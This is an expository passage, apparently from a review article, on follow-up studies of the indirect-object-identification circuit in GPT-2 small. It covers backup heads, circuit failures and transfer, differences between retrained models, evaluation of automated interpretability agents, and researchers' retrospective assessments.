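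The contrast with the intact model is less sharp than it looks from these numbers. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers reaches an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything, so the real backups are evidently not as hidden as the one in the example. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that most of the top-ranked heads are backups, because there are so few backups to find. Only four of the method's top eight heads are among the eight documented backups.

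The test is also somewhat circular, because the eight backups were chosen by looking at what changed after a knockout. Gong and colleagues addressed this by building a second list of backups from the intact model alone, based mainly on attention to "Mary" and the ability to copy names. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.983 on this list, which has five heads. Three are from the original eight, and the other two, 11.1 and 11.6, suggest that the original list was too short.

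Other experiments show that the reaction of these heads affects the logit difference. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the eight documented backups at their normal outputs, so the backups couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. When they instead held the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs, the further drop was 0.90.

The method also narrowed one of the gaps in completeness. When the name movers are removed, the response of a circuit without backups differs from the model's by 0.47. Adding the documented backups reduces this difference to 0.30, and adding the method's top eight instead reduces it to 0.24. The name movers are only one choice of K, though, and a much easier one than those found by greedy search.

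### Whether the backups were dormant

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant heads that become active when the main heads fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that the later heads already respond to the name movers' signal in the intact model, and that a knockout merely shows what happens when that signal weakens.

To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of removing it. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in having the two names exchanged, so that "Mary" is the answer to one and "John" to the other. They then set the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 to

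output(λ) = m + λ · d,

where m is the midpoint between a head's outputs on the two prompts and d is half the difference between them. At λ = 1 the head gives its normal output. At λ = 0 its output no longer favours either name, and at λ = −1 it gives the output that belongs to the other prompt.

At each setting they measured how much every later head contributes to the right answer, by replacing its output with the one from the other prompt in the pair. If a backup switches on only when the name movers fail, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it responds all the time, its contribution should follow a straight line:

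contribution(λ) = own + γ · λ.

A negative slope γ means the head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a head a counterweight. Ten of the heads they studied are in layers 10 and 11, where a change in layer 9 can affect them. Seven of these follow a line with a reliably negative slope.

| Head | Role in the original circuit | Slope γ | Follows the line |
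| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | none | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no, curved |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup name mover | −0.012 | no, near zero |
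| 10.1 | backup name mover | −0.004 | no, near zero |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup effect in the IOI circuit is the release of something already active in the intact model. Their evidence covers only four of the eight documented backups. Those four are among the seven heads that pass the test, although Ahmad and colleagues also label 11.6 a backup. Two other documented backups, 10.1 and 10.6, show no measurable response, and the experiment can't test 9.0 and 9.7 because they are in layer 9 themselves. Of the four backups that behave most like name movers, only 10.10 passes, and it has the smallest slope of the seven.

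The evidence is much stronger for 10.7, whose slope is larger than those of the other six heads combined. This fits copy suppression and supports the idea that a large part of the repair comes from a negative head suppressing less. The curved response of the other negative head, 11.10, seems to come from 10.7 too. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, the response of 11.10 was also linear.

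A head can have a negative slope, and so look like a "counterweight", without working against the right answer in the intact model. Name mover 10.0 has a negative slope, and it normally helps. Any head that helps more when the name movers weaken will have a negative slope, which is also what one would expect of a backup. The counterweight and backup accounts differ over whether the head responds gradually or only after a failure.

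Gong and colleagues' own data support the gradual account. They reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured the average effect of removing one of the eight backups. The effect rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, in almost equal steps with no sign of a threshold. The backups also contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. "Dormant" therefore seems the wrong word for the group as a whole, but the finding that these heads account for much of the repair doesn't depend on their being dormant.

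Results for head 10.6 still conflict. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues find almost no response. Gong and colleagues also remove head 10.0, but that can't change what 10.6 writes, since heads in the same layer don't affect each other.

A more likely reason is that the two experiments remove different things. Setting a name mover's output to zero removes everything it writes, while setting λ to 0 removes only the preference for one name over the other and leaves whatever the outputs for the two names have in common. Head 10.6 may respond to that common part, for instance to whether the name mover has written any name. If so, both measurements are right, and the straight line describes only one of the ways heads compensate.

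The count of seven also depends somewhat on choices in the analysis. With a different reference, all ten heads pass. If Ahmad and colleagues leave out the measurements at λ = 1, two of the reachable heads no longer pass, but 8.10 does, even though it comes before the name movers and can't respond to them. They also acknowledge that their checks show that the response is smooth but don't prove that it is exactly linear. The smooth response casts doubt on a sudden switch in the heads they measured, but it doesn't settle how 10.1, 10.6 and the two backups in layer 9 work.

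## Tests on other prompts, and judgments in hindsight

The authors called their approach "streetlight interpretability" because they studied a behaviour they could already see clearly and expected to be able to explain. They hoped that a task with discrete steps would involve discrete components, and that a single circuit would account for most of the behaviour. When a reader asked for an example of how the circuit might still vary between prompts, they suggested it might vary with the object being given. A dog might plausibly be given a bone but not a kiss, so other components may contribute information about the object's meaning.

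The failures that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found with "the keys" look like an instance of this, though nobody has traced the mechanism. They found a feature in the residual stream that was associated with cryptographic keys and was active on most of the failed prompts and almost none of the others. Removing it didn't help, as success on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they drew new prompts, the failures persisted but were usually most strongly associated with other features.

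### Repeating both names

The three-step algorithm obviously fails when a sentence repeats both names, because the second step removes both and leaves nothing to output. One author came up with prompts that do this after about an hour's thought. One prompt starts with David and Elizabeth working at a school, adds "David had a good day", and stops just before the name of the person Elizabeth gives a bone to. GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence.

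The authors had correctly predicted that such prompts would cause trouble. But the model still ranked the right name higher on 76.6% of them, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The algorithm gives no answer in these cases, so the model must be using something the algorithm leaves out.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the circuit also works on such prompts. They wrote 200 prompts of each kind, adding "Mary was happy" to repeat the right name once and "Mary sat on a bench" to repeat it a second time. The table gives mean logit differences.

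| Occurrences of the right name | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain, but this is an artefact of the knockouts. The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", so the test replaces their outputs at every other position with averages. These heads can then signal that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. The S-inhibition heads therefore suppress "John", which happens to be correct. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject.

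The artefact is harmless on the original prompts, where "John" is the only repeated name. But the circuit, as tested, does not need to locate the repetition, because the experimenter has already chosen that position.

In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to "John", which probably explains much of the model's remaining success. They may attend more to "John" because it is the more recent name or because it is the subject of "gave". These prompts can't separate the two explanations, because "John" is always both.

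Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. Adding ten connections that start from the second "Mary" raised the circuit's logit difference to 77% of the model's. With a third "Mary" and another ten connections, it reached 79%. They also found that the model does better when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence. Head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first, so they suggest that it helps determine which of the two repeated names to suppress, but they left the details to future work.

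They also state that the model prefers the right name "~89%" of the time when that name occurs twice. This figure matches the mean logit difference converted into a probability, e^2.12 / (1 + e^2.12) = 0.89, so it isn't comparable with the authors' 76.6%, which is a share of prompts.

### Names and their order

*Interpretability in the Wild* reports an error rate of 0.7% on a sample of prompts. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on every combination of the paper's names, places and objects in the templates where the repeated name comes first, about 9 million sentences in all. The model scored the wrong name higher on 1.348% of them. Both tests define success the same way, but ronakrm's covers only one of the two name orders, which may account for some of the difference.

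The errors cluster on particular names. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the mean logit difference is 0.02, so on average the model has almost no preference between the two names. When Lisa gives something to anyone else, the mean is 1.82. The model also does badly when Lisa gives something to Alicia, Michelle or Samantha. The error rate was only 0.044% in GPT-2 Medium and 0.064% in GPT-2 Large, and a similar search in those models found no obvious pattern. These results fit Variengien's suspicion that different names activate different structures, but ronakrm looked only at outputs, so we can't tell from the results what those structures are.

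Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked inside the model one prompt at a time. Their method starts from a head that attends from one token to another. It removes contributions from earlier components until the attention falls below a threshold, to find which components wrote the information responsible and in which directions of the residual stream. It then repeats this for the earlier heads. This produces a separate circuit for each prompt, which let Franco and colleagues group prompts by how many connections their circuits share.

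In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, and the wording of the 15 templates made no clear difference. The authors were therefore right that the circuit varies across their prompts, but it seems to vary mainly within templates rather than between them. Wording mattered more in Pythia-160M, another small language model.

The two groups share many components, but name mover 9.9 receives quite different signals in them. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal based on texts that strongly activate it. When the right name comes second, as in "John and Mary", four heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and 9.9 attends to the matching name. When the right name comes first, this signal isn't available, and the model relies on vaguer cues about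 parallel structure.

This is some evidence that the position signal is a label such as "second name" rather than a distance between the two Johns. It isn't conclusive because the descriptions come from a language model and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the test for having a meaningful description. The study also traced only prompts that the model gets right, so it can't explain the failures with Lisa and Katie.

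### Circuits that don't transfer

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They wrote versions of IOI that differ in complexity (for example, three people instead of two), in syntax or in subject matter. For each version they used an automated method to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections, and scored it by

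faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component patched from a different prompt. A circuit transfers if its score on the other version is not much below that of the circuit found there, allowing for noise.

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of versions had circuits that transferred both ways. Six pairs transferred in only one direction and one in neither. With two larger models included, 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways. The test can be passed, since all nine pairs passed it on a simpler task, continuing a repeated sequence. Transfer in only one direction doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanisms differ, because one circuit may contain the other.

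This is compatible with Nainani and colleagues' finding that the model reuses all 26 heads, because they compared heads, while Rai and colleagues compared sets of connections. Nainani and colleagues also had to add connections. The studies also measure faithfulness differently: Nainani and colleagues count it as a failure when a circuit outperforms the model, while Rai and colleagues count only shortfalls. By the latter rule, the original circuit would probably transfer to the prompts with both names repeated.

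Another of their experiments bears more directly on the authors' circuit. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they found one circuit for addition and one for a task about which object is in which box. Each did badly on the other task, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. When they ran the same search on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. It contained connections from both earlier circuits. So a circuit with a high faithfulness score isn't necessarily one mechanism. The authors averaged over both orders of the names, and their circuit may well be a blend of two partly different ones.

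### Training the model again

Even a correct account of GPT-2 small might describe a mechanism specific to one training run. *Same behavior, different mechanism* compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from each other only in their random seed. The study uses pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. It replaces the outputs of a few heads at the final "to" with their outputs on the other prompt, and counts a success if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. It defines the size of the circuit as the smallest number of heads whose replacement succeeds on more than 90% of pairs.

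GPT-2 small needs three heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), as no two heads succeed on more than 47% of prompt pairs. These are three of the circuit's four S-inhibition heads, so a quite different method picked out the same part of the model. Each of the five retrained models needs only two heads, one in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. All six models rank the names correctly on about 99% of prompts.

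The counts of two and three do not contradict the paper's count of 26, because they include only heads that carry the answer at the last position, not those that detect the repetition. They also depend on the threshold. GPT-2 small's three heads succeed on 90.5% of pairs, which is just enough to pass. At a threshold of 95%, it needs four heads, while the retrained models need two or three. The retrained models also used a different training recipe from GPT-2 small, so the contrast may not be due to chance alone. But chance does matter, because the five retrained models differ among themselves. At the 95% threshold, one of them went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, with little change in accuracy.

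### The circuit as an answer key

Five researchers searched for the circuit by hand. In 2023 one of them, Conmy, and other colleagues published a method that automates the search, and faster versions followed. According to Rai and colleagues, these methods score every connection in the model by how much it affects the output, average the scores over the prompts, and keep connections in order of rank until the circuit performs well enough. The faster versions estimate the effects from gradients instead of removing each connection in turn.

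Researchers then needed to check the results, and a circuit that people had already worked out was a convenient reference. Franco and colleagues, for example, partly evaluate their method by its overlap with published circuits, including this one. But this comparison can penalize a method for finding something real that the published circuit omits. Heads 11.1 and 11.6, which Gong and colleagues identified as likely backups, would count as errors.

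In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found further problems when they automated the next step, working out what each head does. They gave an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 a list of the heads in a circuit and tools for running experiments on them. A second language model then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent did fairly well across six circuits, but so did a version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

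Some disagreements were due to errors in the answer key. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but on ordinary text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Claude had also memorised the IOI circuit. Without any experiments, it listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads correctly, but it added heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the three duplicate token heads in the published circuit. To test whether the agent was just reciting, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it was using the evidence to some extent. With less scrambling its accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that it recognised the pattern despite the scrambled results or that it remembered the answer.

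They propose a check that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the groups separate by this measure, the original paper's classes scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups and an average of 0.03 for the agent's groups. This gives the classification some support that doesn't depend on the paper's own descriptions.

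### What reviewers and authors made of it

Chan and Nanda reviewed the work about a year after it came out, for the annual review on the forum where the post appeared. Nanda called it one of his favourite interpretability papers of 2022. He valued its use of causal interventions to find a whole circuit and its focus on a narrow set of prompts, which let researchers set aside whatever else a head does. He also thought a single example was enough to establish that backup and negative heads exist. The negative heads led to work on copy suppression that he supervised. By the time of his review, though, he thought finding more circuits of this kind was reaching diminishing returns.

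Chan also credited the work with showing that patching could find circuits in a real language model and with attracting academic interest to the field. But he thought the original presentation was misleading. As he recalled, the authors did not make clear that the task only requires ranking the two names until a critical reviewer objected. He also worried that influential studies of neat, algorithmic tasks had drawn attention away from the looser heuristics and memorised patterns in language models.

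His most general criticism concerns percentages of recovered performance. Suppose random guessing has a loss of 10, the model has a loss of 2.1 and the part of it that researchers can explain has a loss of 2.6. The explanation then recovers

(10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) = 94%

of the model's performance. That sounds nearly complete, but a model a hundred or a thousand times smaller might also reach a loss of 2.6. If so, the explanation could miss everything that makes the larger model interesting. Chan stressed that this applies to circuit research on real models in general. It matters less for IOI itself, which GPT-2 small already does well, than for anyone hoping to extend the approach to the most capable models.

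In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Redwood Research, 2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt were harsher about Redwood's interpretability work as a whole. Shlegeris recalled encouraging Wang to find the biggest circuit ever, and thought the result had helped the field, if only by showing that models are sometimes less neat than researchers hope.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also did interpretability research at Redwood, described a project whose task wasn't chosen for being easy to interpret. He had tried to explain how small language models choose between "is" and "was", a choice that accounts for a relatively large part of their prediction error. He found many small heuristics and corrections to them, with no simple way to write them all down. Redwood never published most of this work, so it's hard to assess, but the result fits the authors' warning about their choice of task. Greenblatt complained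 that researchers in the field find part of how a model does something and then present it as the explanation.

Around December 2022, weeks after the IOI paper appeared, Shlegeris concluded that this kind of interpretability was much less promising than he had believed. One reason was the low causal scrubbing scores. Another was that most of the practical problems he and Greenblatt considered seemed to have an easier approach that didn't require detailed explanations. In hindsight, Shlegeris said, "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically". He would rather have spent the time on how AI development might go and what a plan for making it safe should contain. His judgment is more about Redwood's priorities than about the circuit, and he still thinks interpretability research may be worthwhile for other reasons.

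Nanda stayed in the field, but in late 2025 he and his team at Google DeepMind announced a move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what they called "pragmatic" interpretability. They thought progress on the more ambitious goal had been disappointing, and that researchers can easily overestimate how much they understand unless they test their methods on a task with a measurable outcome. They now start from a safety problem and try the simplest method first. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say they drew a similar lesson in 2023, when they began to insist on comparing every method with simple baselines.
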